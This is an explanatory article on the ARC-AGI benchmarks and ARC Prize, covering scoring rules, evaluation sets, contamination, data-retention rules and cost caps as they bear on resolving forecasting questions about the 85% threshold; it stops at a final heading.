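# ARC-AGI and the ARC Prize: resolving score thresholds that carry cost and privacy rules

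## ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize and the 85% threshold

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of benchmarks, or fixed sets of problems used to compare AI systems. The first two versions consist of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule, that people can usually solve but AI systems failed to solve for years. The ARC Prize began in 2024 as a contest to solve them, and its organisers set a score of 85% for the largest award, the Grand Prize. Forecasters soon put probabilities on when AI would reach 85%, but a system can score above that on ARC-AGI puzzles and still not qualify for the prize.

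### The puzzles and the scoring rule

Each puzzle, or task, opens with a few demonstration pairs. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver then receives a new grid, the test input, and has to produce the output. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and a program receives as digits. Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

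```
               input          output

first pair     0 3 0          0 0 0
               0 0 0    ->    0 0 0
               0 0 0          0 3 0

second pair    2 0 0          0 0 0
               0 0 5    ->    0 0 0
               0 0 0          2 0 5

third pair     4 0 0          0 0 0
               0 0 0    ->    4 0 0
               7 0 0          7 0 0

test           0 6 0
               1 0 0    ->      ?
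               0 8 0
```

The first two pairs fit a simple rule: every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. The third pair shows that this is not quite right. The 7 already occupies the bottom of its column, so the 4 comes to rest on top of it. The cells behave like falling blocks, and in the test grid the 1 drops to the bottom left corner while the 6 lands on the 8:

```
0 0 0
0 6 0
1 8 0
```

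The solver isn't told the rule in words, and the next puzzle follows a different one. A solver who overlooked the third pair and left the 6 in the top row would get seven of the nine cells right but score zero. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, an answer counts only if its shape, colours and positions all match the solution. Some teams track the share of correct cells during development, but this is not the official score.

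The original 2019 rule allowed a solver three attempts at each test input, and the ARC Prize contest allows two.

Most puzzles have one test input, but a few have two or three, so the score can depend on how partly solved puzzles are counted. In 2019, a puzzle counted as solved only if the solver got every test input right, and the score was the share of puzzles solved. Under the contest rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, entrants instead submit exactly two candidate outputs for each test input and earn credit for that input if either one matches. Their score is the average over all test outputs, so a set of 100 puzzles can yield a percentage score that is not a whole number.

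Whether a score counts test outputs or whole puzzles can decide which side of a threshold the same answers fall on. Suppose that ten puzzles in a set of 100 have two test inputs each, so the set requires 110 outputs. A system solves 80 of the 90 ordinary puzzles, gets both outputs right on four of the double ones and gets one output right on each of the other six. It scores 85.5% by outputs (94 out of 110) but only 84% by whole puzzles, which is short of 85%. Real sets leave less room for this because puzzles with several test inputs are rare, though one or two can still change the result near a threshold. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) counted 16 such puzzles among the 400 in the public training set and 19 among the 400 in the harder public evaluation set.

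### Chollet's benchmark and the 2024 contest

The AI researcher François Chollet made the first version to accompany his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill at any particular task. A system can become very good at a task through enough practice, or because its designers built in the necessary knowledge, and its score is then little guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. Chollet therefore wanted problems that nobody could prepare for. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic counting, which children typically have before age four, and they require no language or facts about the world.

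Chollet held the first contest in 2020 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden test puzzles by brute-force search through possible programs. Two more contests followed in 2022 and 2023, run with Lab42, a Swiss non-profit laboratory. By the start of 2024 the best score had risen only to about a third.

That year Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize. Their first contest ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024. It offered a Grand Prize of $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private evaluation set of 100 unpublished puzzles, $50,000 for the leading scores and $75,000 for papers (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*).

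Entries for the prize ran offline on Kaggle's machines, with limited hardware and time, and winners had to publish their code. ARC Prize (2024) defended these terms in its *Day 1 Update*, written a day after the launch, when limited computing power was already the most common complaint. Its main argument, based on Chollet's definition, was that if efficiency did not matter, one could build intelligence out of brute-force search, which is not how people reason. Cutting off the internet made cheating harder and lowered the risk that test puzzles would leak into a system's training. The publication requirement was a counterweight to companies that keep their research secret. The organisers also wrote that if somebody beat the benchmark in private, the prize would stay open until someone reproduced the work openly.

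Nobody won the Grand Prize in 2024. When ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners of the smaller awards, it promised to hold the contest every year until a system beat the benchmark.

### Where the 85% came from

On launch day, ARC Prize equated the 85% threshold with the average human score on the public evaluation puzzles. It withdrew that claim in the *Day 1 Update* after a reader objected that published studies had tested people only on the easier training puzzles. The organisers said they had considered a target of 95% to 100%, and called their choice of 85% "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because it was in line with the existing literature and was high enough to count the benchmark as solved while leaving room for flaws in the puzzles.

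There was little literature on this. In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person ten puzzles from a pool of 40. The average success rate per puzzle was 83.8%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell linked the prize threshold to this result in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. But all 40 puzzles came from the training set, and the selection was limited to puzzles with a single test input and an output grid no larger than 15 by 15. Participants also had three attempts, one more than the contest would allow.

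LeGris and colleagues published better data in September 2024, three months into the contest. They tested 1,729 people across all 800 public puzzles, with about ten people attempting each one.

| Who took the test | Puzzles | Attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 online workers (Johnson and colleagues) | 40 from the training set | 3 | 83.8% |
| 784 online workers (LeGris and colleagues) | all 400 in the training set | 3 | 76.2% |
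| 948 online workers (LeGris and colleagues) | all 400 in the public evaluation set | 3 | 64.2% |
| The same 948 | the same 400 | 2 | 60.2% |
| Two testers (Chollet and colleagues) | the original private evaluation set | not stated | 97% and 98% |

With two attempts per puzzle, as in the contest, the average online worker scored about 25 points below the prize threshold on the evaluation puzzles. About a quarter of the participants in that part of the study dropped out early, so LeGris and colleagues also calculated what the average would have been if the dropouts had solved every puzzle they skipped. That average was 65.4%, still far below the threshold. If anything, the comparison favors the human participants, because they learned whether their first attempt was wrong before making the second, and the researchers marked only the first test input of each puzzle.

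Yet all but 10 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one participant, and the organisers' two testers, who each came close to a perfect score, together solved the whole private set. The 85% threshold is therefore well above the average online worker's score on the harder puzzles and well below a careful expert's. The organisers chose it with human performance roughly in mind, and reaching it does not show that a system matches people in general.

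### Why forecasters adopted the number

A forecasting question asks about an event whose outcome is not yet known but can be checked later. Participants state probabilities, and the platform scores them once the outcome is known. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to YES scores 0.01 if the answer is YES and 0.81 if it is NO.

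A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the text that defines which outcome makes it resolve YES, NO or to a given date. Good criteria specify the quantity, the deadline and the deciding source, and cover foreseeable accidents such as a postponed contest. Forecasters are predicting how the question will resolve under that text, even if the headline suggests a different question.

Much of what people want to know about AI is hard to turn into a forecasting question. Two forecasters can disagree for years about whether a machine "reasons". A prize threshold avoids this problem because the organisers have already chosen a number, set a date and hidden the test puzzles. With $600,000 at stake, they also have good reason to check a winning entry closely. The ARC Prize's organisers also claimed a connection with artificial general intelligence, which made its threshold more interesting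 than most.

Question writers soon used the 85% threshold. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), on the public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open, opened on 14 June 2024, three days after the contest did. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges, from "less than 40%" to "85% or higher". The outcome would depend on the organisers' announcement of the winners, and the question's closing date would move if the contest's did. The background text quoted the organisers' line that "Humans easily score 85% in ARC", although they had corrected their claim about the human average two days earlier.

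The criteria tied this question to the first prize winner of one contest, so a system that scored 90% elsewhere would not have affected the answer. A question that asked only whether any AI would reach "85% on ARC" by some date would have used the same number without the contest's rules. In June 2024, the best systems solved about a third of the puzzles, so few people had reason to care about the difference.

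### Timeline

- November 2019: Chollet publishes the benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1.
- June 2024: the ARC Prize opens its first contest, with the Grand Prize set at 85% on the private evaluation set.
- December 2024: OpenAI's o3 model scores 87.5%, as Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* reported, on a different hidden set and outside the prize contest. A month later ARC Prize (2025) announces that it will become a non-profit foundation.
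- March 2025: ARC Prize announces ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, and bases that year's contest on it.
- March 2026: ARC Prize announces ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with interactive games.
- December 2026: the foundation releases its 2026 results on the 4th. Four teams have passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the first Grand Prize goes to Yi-Chia Chen, whose system scored 91.25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 already stood at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, in the table of model scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page.

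## Checking which set of tasks a score comes from

Few of the ARC-AGI scores in the news come from the puzzles that decide the Grand Prize. ARC Prize keeps three sets of test puzzles for each of the two grid versions, and only one set counts for the prize. Anyone resolving a question about "85% on ARC" first has to find out which set the score comes from.

### The three evaluation sets

Anyone can download the public evaluation set, solutions included, so developers can practise on it, and it can end up in a language model's training data by accident. ARC Prize has not published the semi-private evaluation set, but it sends those puzzles to companies' servers whenever it tests their models. The set is called "semi-private" because some puzzles may leak over time, according to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private evaluation set, which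 determines the results of the competition track.

| Set | Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 | Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 | Who sees them | Where the scores appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation set | 400 | 120 | anyone | developers' own reports, Community Leaderboard |
| Semi-private evaluation set | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, and model providers during a test | Verified Leaderboard, interim contest standings |
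| Private evaluation set | 100 | 120 | a few trusted parties | final contest ranking, Grand Prize |

Outside developers post their results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Those scores are self-reported and come from public puzzles, unless ARC Prize has run the system on the semi-private set.

In the testing policy, "private tasks" means all unpublished tasks, including semi-private ones, so a headline about a score on "ARC's private tasks" could refer to either the semi-private or the private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that interim scores during a contest on ARC-AGI-2 come from the semi-private set. A team that scores above 85% a month before the deadline has therefore not yet shown that it can reach 85% on the private set.

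A leaderboard can keep its name while the puzzles behind its scores change. ARC Prize opened what is now the Verified Leaderboard in 2024 as ARC-AGI-Pub. The headline score then came from the public evaluation set, and ARC Prize used the semi-private set only as a check, according to its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. By December the headline scores came from 100 semi-private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). So a question written at the launch about "the top score on ARC-AGI-Pub" would have referred to different puzzles by the end of the year. The term "verified" has been more precise since November 2025, when ARC Prize announced that it would recognise only scores from its own verification process on hidden puzzles.

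### Why the private set excludes commercial models

A commercial model such as GPT-4o runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Testing it requires sending each puzzle over the internet, after which the puzzle's secrecy depends on what the company does with its records. The contest's offline rule avoids that risk for the private evaluation set, but it requires teams to upload their entire system, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

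Teams can do this with a model whose weights are free to download, such as Llama 3, which ARC Prize gave as an example in 2024, but not with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5, whose developers do not release the weights. A company could therefore own a model that solves every ARC puzzle but have no score on the private set.

For this reason, the best scores on the two hidden sets can differ widely. In the 2025 contest, the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. Late that year, ARC Prize verified a score of 54% on the other hidden set for a system the company Poetiq built around Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Pro. A question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles" would have had two defensible answers, 30 points apart.

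### How far scores differ between sets

The same system can score very differently on two sets. When ARC Prize launched its leaderboard in 2024, it published results for five systems on both the public and the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, built one that had GPT-4o write many small programs for each puzzle and submitted the most promising ones. Another, icecuber, won the 2020 contest. The other three were commercial models given minimal instructions.

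| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private evaluation set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's system, with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | +1 |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | −22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | −3.5 |

On the public puzzles, icecuber was three points behind Greenblatt's system. On the semi-private ones it was 26 points behind.

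ARC Prize had intended the sets to be equally hard and wrote that it did not know exactly why they weren't. It offered several possible explanations: the small number of puzzles, contamination (test puzzles or their solutions in a model's training data), systems fitted too closely to the public examples, and an uncorrected difference in difficulty.

If the puzzles in a set are a random draw from a large pool, and a system would solve a share p of that pool, its score on n puzzles will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. For icecuber, this is 2.4 points on 400 public puzzles and 3.8 points on 100 semi-private ones. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 4.5 points. Icecuber's gap of 22 points is almost five times that, far too large to attribute to chance. Claude's gap of seven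 points is only 1.7 times its standard error, so chance might account for it.

Contamination is a plausible cause of the commercial models' drops. ARC Prize pointed out that many language models train on data from the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public solutions are stored. But icecuber is a search program from 2020 and did not learn from GitHub, so its drop must come mostly from overfitting, easier public puzzles, or both. Greenblatt's result is weak evidence against a difference in difficulty. His system did no worse on the semi-private set, but the standard error of that comparison is about 5.5 points, so a true drop of nearly ten points could have produced the same two scores.

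Later results also suggest that scores drop from the public set to the semi-private one. A team at MIT reported 53% on the public evaluation set in 2024. It then combined its method with one from researchers at Cornell, and the joint system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that Poetiq, in its own analysis, noted that many language models do much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. Poetiq expected its own system to lose points on ARC-AGI-1 too, but fewer on ARC-AGI-2, whose sets ARC Prize had matched more closely.

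ARC Prize now allows for these differences when it verifies an outside developer's system. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are in "good agreement", and the permitted gap depends on the version:

| Version | Permitted gap | Which set is easier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | neither, by design |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | semi-private |

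The bands are meant to catch systems that have memorized the public puzzles, and icecuber would have failed the first one. But the sets are still not interchangeable. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize would regard scores of 90% on the public set and 81% on the semi-private set as consistent, although they fall on opposite sides of 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a public score is more likely to understate the verified one.

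The three-point band is narrow compared with the differences that chance alone can produce. If a system's true rate is 85% on both of ARC-AGI-2's 120-puzzle sets, and the puzzles are random draws, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 4.6 points. A system with no overfitting would then miss the band about half the time. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this error but probably does not remove it. At its highest reasoning setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, passed 114 of the 120 public puzzles (95%) and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That 4.6-point gap would be too wide for an outside submission, but ARC Prize does not list the band as a condition for the commercial models it selects and tests itself.

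### Privacy rules and contamination

ARC Prize protects the semi-private puzzles mainly through zero data retention, an agreement that a model provider will not keep the puzzles sent to it. It requires this of every provider whose models it tests, and signs further confidentiality agreements where they apply. Its staff read the code of outside submissions to check that it does not log sensitive information or call unknown services. They also leave web search off, because a model could put a puzzle into a search query. These measures reduce leakage but do not rule it out, so ARC Prize also aims to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

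ARC Prize looks for leaks by tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores. Public puzzles are more exposed, so if the gap narrows over time, semi-private puzzles may be leaking too. This signal weakens as scores approach 100%, because a system that solves nearly every puzzle has little room to do worse on one set than on the other. Opus 5 passed 395 of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public puzzles (98.75%) and scored 97.5% on the semi-private set. That gap of 1.25 percentage points would be small even if no puzzle had ever leaked.

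Chollet and colleagues found a more direct sign of contamination when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their software gave the model grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours people see in ARC puzzles. The researchers took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

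The colour scheme is public, so its appearance does not show that any hidden puzzle had leaked. Chollet and colleagues argued that even without a leak, a model trained on a great deal of public ARC material can do better on puzzles it has never seen, if the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones. They believed this was happening with both grid versions, but could not tell whether developers had done it on purpose or measure how many points it added. Zero data retention does not prevent this, because it can happen without anyone having access to the hidden puzzles.

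Contamination of this kind usually changes what a score means but not how a forecasting question resolves. A verified 86% still counts as 86% unless the criteria exclude models that trained on ARC data, and few outsiders could check whether a model had. However, if ARC Prize concludes that someone has deliberately targeted its evaluation sets, it may invalidate the result and remove it from the Verified Leaderboard, possibly after a question has already resolved on it.

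### The halt in testing Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the privacy rules kept a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, off the Verified Leaderboard. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. This retention rule was meant to help detect misuse. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. But the rule was incompatible with the agreement that ARC Prize requires.

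ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish the scores if it could test the model without handing over the puzzles. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported this and that other evaluators also withheld their unpublished prompts. The article called the puzzles ARC Prize's "private test set", but verified tests use the semi-private one.

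On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide after a directive from the US government, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Evaluates Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. While access was suspended, changing the retention terms alone would not have produced a score.

The existing terms still applied to Anthropic's other models, so ARC Prize could publish verified scores for Opus 5 on 24 July. Around that time, ARC Prize also put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at about 20% on ARC-AGI-3, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. But ARC Prize's results table lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, so the 20% could not have settled a question that required a verified score.

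The retention rule still applied to business customers on 19 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic relaxed it after the release of Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic later extended this temporary option to Fable 5.2, according to its *Covered Models*.

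ARC Prize has since added Fable 5 to its table, with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The zero-retention option is the most likely explanation, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention ARC Prize. The "ARC" in the announcement is the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a banking-sector body. ARC Prize's table does not give the date or terms of the test. The row shows the model's release date, 9 June, so a reader could easily conclude that the scores existed in June.

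Suppose a question had asked whether Fable 5 would have a verified score of at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by a deadline that fell during the halt. With no score by then, the question would have resolved NO if its criteria required a published result, even though the model later scored above the threshold. Other criteria might cancel the question or extend the deadline. If a published result is required, a forecaster has to estimate both the chance that the model would reach 85% if tested and the chance that ARC Prize publishes a result in time. If these are 90% and 60%, the forecast should be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Once ARC Prize has declined to test the model, the forecast should fall close to zero, even though there is no new evidence about the model's ability.

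When ARC Prize tests a model before release, it allows itself up to 30 days after the release to publish the result. A system may therefore pass 85% before a deadline without the public finding out until afterwards.

### Sampling error near 85%

A score close to the threshold may owe its position to the particular puzzles in the set. The 87.5% that OpenAI's o3 scored in December 2024 is a good example. On a set of 100 puzzles, the standard error is

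```
√(0.875 × 0.125 / 100) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points
```

The score is 2.5 points above the threshold, which is less than one standard error. A rough 95% range for the share of similar puzzles the system would solve is 81% to 94%.

If a question asks only for the score on a given set, this uncertainty doesn't affect the resolution, since 87.5 is more than 85. It does matter for inferring a result on another set. If the same system took a second set of 100 equally hard puzzles, chance would affect both scores. The standard error of their difference would be about 4.7 points, and the system would have somewhat more than a one in four chance of scoring below 85% the second time. The inference is weaker still if the sets differ in difficulty, as ARC Prize found its first sets did.

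Forecasters can also use a system's true solve rate to calculate its chance of reaching a threshold. A system that would solve 80% of an endless supply of such puzzles has about a 13% chance of solving at least 85 out of 100. At a true rate of 85% the chance is 57%, and at 90% it is 96%. When a question is about whether *any* system will reach the threshold, each additional system raises the chance. Five systems with a true rate of 80% would have about an even chance of producing at least one score of 85% or more if their results were independent. The chance is lower because they all face the same puzzles, which makes their results partly correlated.

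A score depends on luck in the run as well as in the choice of puzzles, because a language model may solve a puzzle on one run and fail it on the next. ARC Prize nevertheless reports a single run rather than an average of several. If a system always solves 75 of 100 puzzles, never solves five, and solves each of the other 20 half the time, its long-run average is exactly 85%, but single runs vary around this with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and about two in five fall short of the threshold. Averaging four runs would halve this variation but wouldn't reduce the luck in which 100 puzzles are in the set.

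Opus 5's results on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles hint at this kind of variation. The model solved eight puzzles at its maximum reasoning setting that it failed at "high", the setting one step below. But it also solved three at "high" that it failed at the maximum, which is hard to explain if more reasoning always helps and chance plays no part.

A single run costs less than several, which matters under a cap of $10,000 a run, and it sends the hidden puzzles to a company's servers fewer times. It also gives a question one number to resolve on. But ARC Prize often tests the same model at several reasoning settings, each with its own score, so a model can get more than one chance to cross a threshold.

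Technical failures can also lower a score. ARC Prize marks missing answers as incorrect, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. It labels some results "preview", which means they are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing.

ARC Prize does not always repeat old tests when its method changes. In 2026 it rewrote the standard instructions that models receive for ARC-AGI-3 but left the scores of six earlier models unchanged, according to its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Retesting them would have cost an estimated $40,000.

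## Checking what a run cost against the cap

A score from the right set of puzzles can still fail to count if the run cost too much. The ARC Prize limits the hardware and time an entry may use, and the Verified Leaderboard has a cost cap in dollars. Both limits exist because developers can often raise a score by paying for more computing power.

### Why the organisers limit computing power

One way to try to solve a grid puzzle is to define a small set of operations, called a domain-specific language, such as "rotate the grid" or "recolour the largest object". A computer then tries every sequence of them until one turns all the demonstration inputs into their outputs. With 100 operations, each extra step makes the search a hundred times longer, so there are a million three-step programs and ten billion five-step ones. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that this kind of search could solve ARC-AGI with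 no limit on computing power, and that for the owner of a data centre it "wouldn't even be that expensive".

The 2020 contest gave this some support. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues later found that 49% of the puzzles had been solved by at least one team, and every team had used some form of brute-force search. A system that pooled all the entries could have scored at most 49%, because it would still have had to choose two answers per test input from all those the entries proposed. The best single entry of this type had reached 40% by the end of 2024.

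Language models improved the search, but scores still rose with more computing. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a system like Greenblatt's, which wrote thousands of programs per puzzle, could reach 85% if it wrote about 100 million, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. That is a long extrapolation, and the true figure could be very different, but their general point doesn't depend on it. When a system can keep searching for as long as someone pays, its score reflects both the approach and the compute budget. Whether a system reaches 85% with no cost cap therefore depends partly on how much someone will spend.

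### Hardware for the prize, dollars for the leaderboard

Entries on the competition track run on Kaggle's machines, so the organisers limit the type of graphics processor (GPU) and the number of hours. The best entry of 2023 used all its running time. ARC Prize gave this as the reason for raising the limit in 2024, and expected to keep raising it.

| Contest | Hardware for one entry | Time | Organisers' estimate of its value |
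|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | one GPU, weaker than a P100 | 5 hours | none given |
| 2024 | one P100 GPU | 12 hours | about $10 |
| 2025 | four L4 GPUs | 12 hours | about $50 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | left to the launch on Kaggle | left to the launch on Kaggle | none given |

The dollar values are a poor guide to computing power. ARC Prize said in its 2025 rules that the new machines had double the compute of 2024, but its estimate of their value rose fivefold. For 2026, ARC Prize asked for 85% "within the Kaggle efficiency limits" and gave no dollar figure. The two 2026 contests also use different hardware, since ARC Prize's starter kit reserves the RTX 6000 GPU for ARC-AGI-3 entries.

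Low limits also keep the contest affordable. Teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues. If each had used its full $50, the total would have been about $760,000, compared with more than $150 million at $10,000 each.

Since 2024, the leaderboard has had a $10,000 cap on the cost of one run over the semi-private set. When an outside developer sets a new high score, ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 of the cost of verification. It deliberately left a gap between this amount and the cap to encourage developers to make their code cheaper to run. ARC Prize's testing policy also requires outside submissions to finish within 12 hours, although developers may rent as many outside computers as the cap allows.

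In 2024 the leaderboard allowed about a thousand times as much spending per entry as the contest did, but the best scores were close, at 53.6% on the leaderboard and 55.5% in the contest. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that beating the benchmark might not require massive computing power. But the two scores come from different sets of puzzles, and the leaderboard's leader, Jeremy Berman, did not spend the full allowance. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts his cost at about $29 a task, or $2,900 for the 100 semi-private puzzles.

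### Two figures for the 2025 contest

Sources give two different cost limits for the 2025 Grand Prize, one about six times the other. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reported that entries could spend no more than $0.42 a task. The organisers' rules required a score of 85% on the private evaluation set at "an approximate $2.5/task efficiency".

The lower figure follows from the hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* for a time described the contest limit as $50 for 120 evaluation tasks, or about $0.42 each. The rules do not explain the higher figure, which would allow $300 for the same 120 tasks.

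Counting the tasks that an entry had to process gives a third figure. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026), drawing on its own team's entry, reports that the 2025 machines had to process 240 tasks in 12 hours. That matches the semi-private and private sets combined, at 120 tasks each. Dividing $50 by 240 gives $0.21 per task, very close to the $0.20 that ARC Prize reported for the winning team, NVARC. Charging the whole run to the 120 private tasks alone would put NVARC's cost at about $0.40 per task.

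For entries in the contest, the discrepancy makes no difference. Kaggle stops every run after 12 hours, so an entry cannot spend more than about $0.42 per private puzzle and meets the $2.50 condition automatically. It matters when someone asks whether a system outside the contest was "cheap enough for the prize". Three ARC-AGI-2 results that ARC Prize (2025) published with the contest's winners show how the limits sort them:

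| System | Cost per task | 120 tasks | Within $50? | Within $300 ($2.50 a task)? | Within $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | $0.20 | $24 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.20 | $264 | no | yes | yes |
| Poetiq's system on Gemini 3 Pro | $30 | $3,600 | no | no | yes |

Claude Opus 4.5's cost falls between the two contest figures, so the model would meet a question's cost limit if that limit came from the rules, but not if it came from the press report. In either case, the model could not enter the offline contest. Poetiq's run was well under the leaderboard cap but $1,100 above the maximum reimbursement. ARC Prize also gives the run's cost as $31 a task, which changes the total to $3,720 but doesn't change any of the answers.

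### What counts as cost

ARC Prize usually publishes cost per task but caps the cost of the whole run, so the permitted cost per task depends on the size of the set. A $10,000 cap allows $100 a task on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, $83 a task on the 120 of ARC-AGI-2, and $182 a game on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) includes a comparison in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $77.16 a task on ARC-AGI-2. Over 120 tasks that is $9,259, just under the cap, but 130 tasks at the same rate would have exceeded it.

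Failed requests can also raise the cost of a run. Land's own system cost $38.99 a task on the semi-private set, partly because OpenAI's service was unstable and the system had to repeat many requests. Zero data retention also disabled the model's tools, including the code execution that made up much of the system's cost on the public puzzles. The cost of Land's public run was therefore a poor predictor of the cost of the verified run.

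The leaderboard calculates cost from a model's public price, usually per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), rather than from what the computation costs the provider. This makes scores easy to check, but it also means a company could bring a model under the cap by cutting its price, even if it lost money on every request.

Developers of a model that isn't for sale can calculate its running cost from the rental price of the hardware. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a small model that took 0.85 seconds per task on an H200 GPU. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that is $0.0007 per task.

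The comparison with people depends even more on which costs are counted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calculates that human testers were paid about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculates the cost of only the energy a tester's brain used, priced as electricity, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

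**ARC Prize counts only the cost of running a system on the test.** Entrants may spend any amount on training beforehand. According to NVIDIA, whose researchers formed the NVARC team, heavy reasoning methods could not finish within Kaggle's time limit, so the team did the complex reasoning in advance. It used larger models to generate artificial puzzles, then trained smaller models on these puzzles to run quickly during the test. The $0.20 a task covers only running the smaller models on the test.

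If training costs T dollars and running costs r dollars a task, the full cost over n tasks is r + T/n per task. If a team spends $12,000 on training, this adds $100 a task over 120 tasks, so a system that cost $0.20 a task by the leaderboard's method now costs $100.20. This calculation would be misleading for a general-purpose model, since millions of people use it for other things and ARC tasks account for almost none of its training. It is fairer for a system built only to solve ARC tasks. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde counted both training and running costs for a small model that trains in two hours on a single A100 GPU, and reported that the total was less than the cost of running most systems based on language models.

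Anyone writing a question with a cost condition has to specify whether the price on the day of the test or on the day of resolution counts. ARC Prize's policy refers to publicly available rates but sets no date for them, and it does not mention recalculating old runs. If a run costs $12,000 and the provider cuts its prices by 20% a month later, the same computation would cost $9,600 and fit under the cap.

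**Models without a price.** Companies sometimes let ARC Prize test a model before it goes on sale. The organisers then estimate the run's cost using the price of a similar model. Leaderboard footnotes mark two such estimates, one based on OpenAI's o1-pro and the other on Gemini 3 Pro. The second is probably for Deep Think, whose run was $741 below the cap. If the borrowed price was 8% too low, the model should not have been listed.

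The error can be much larger. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts o3-preview's most expensive setting at $20,000 a task, while BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports about $30,000, an estimate that used o1-pro's price as a stand-in for o3's. A single task at either price would exceed the cap for a whole run, so the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the run met the cap.

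### The GPT-6 Astra runs above the cap

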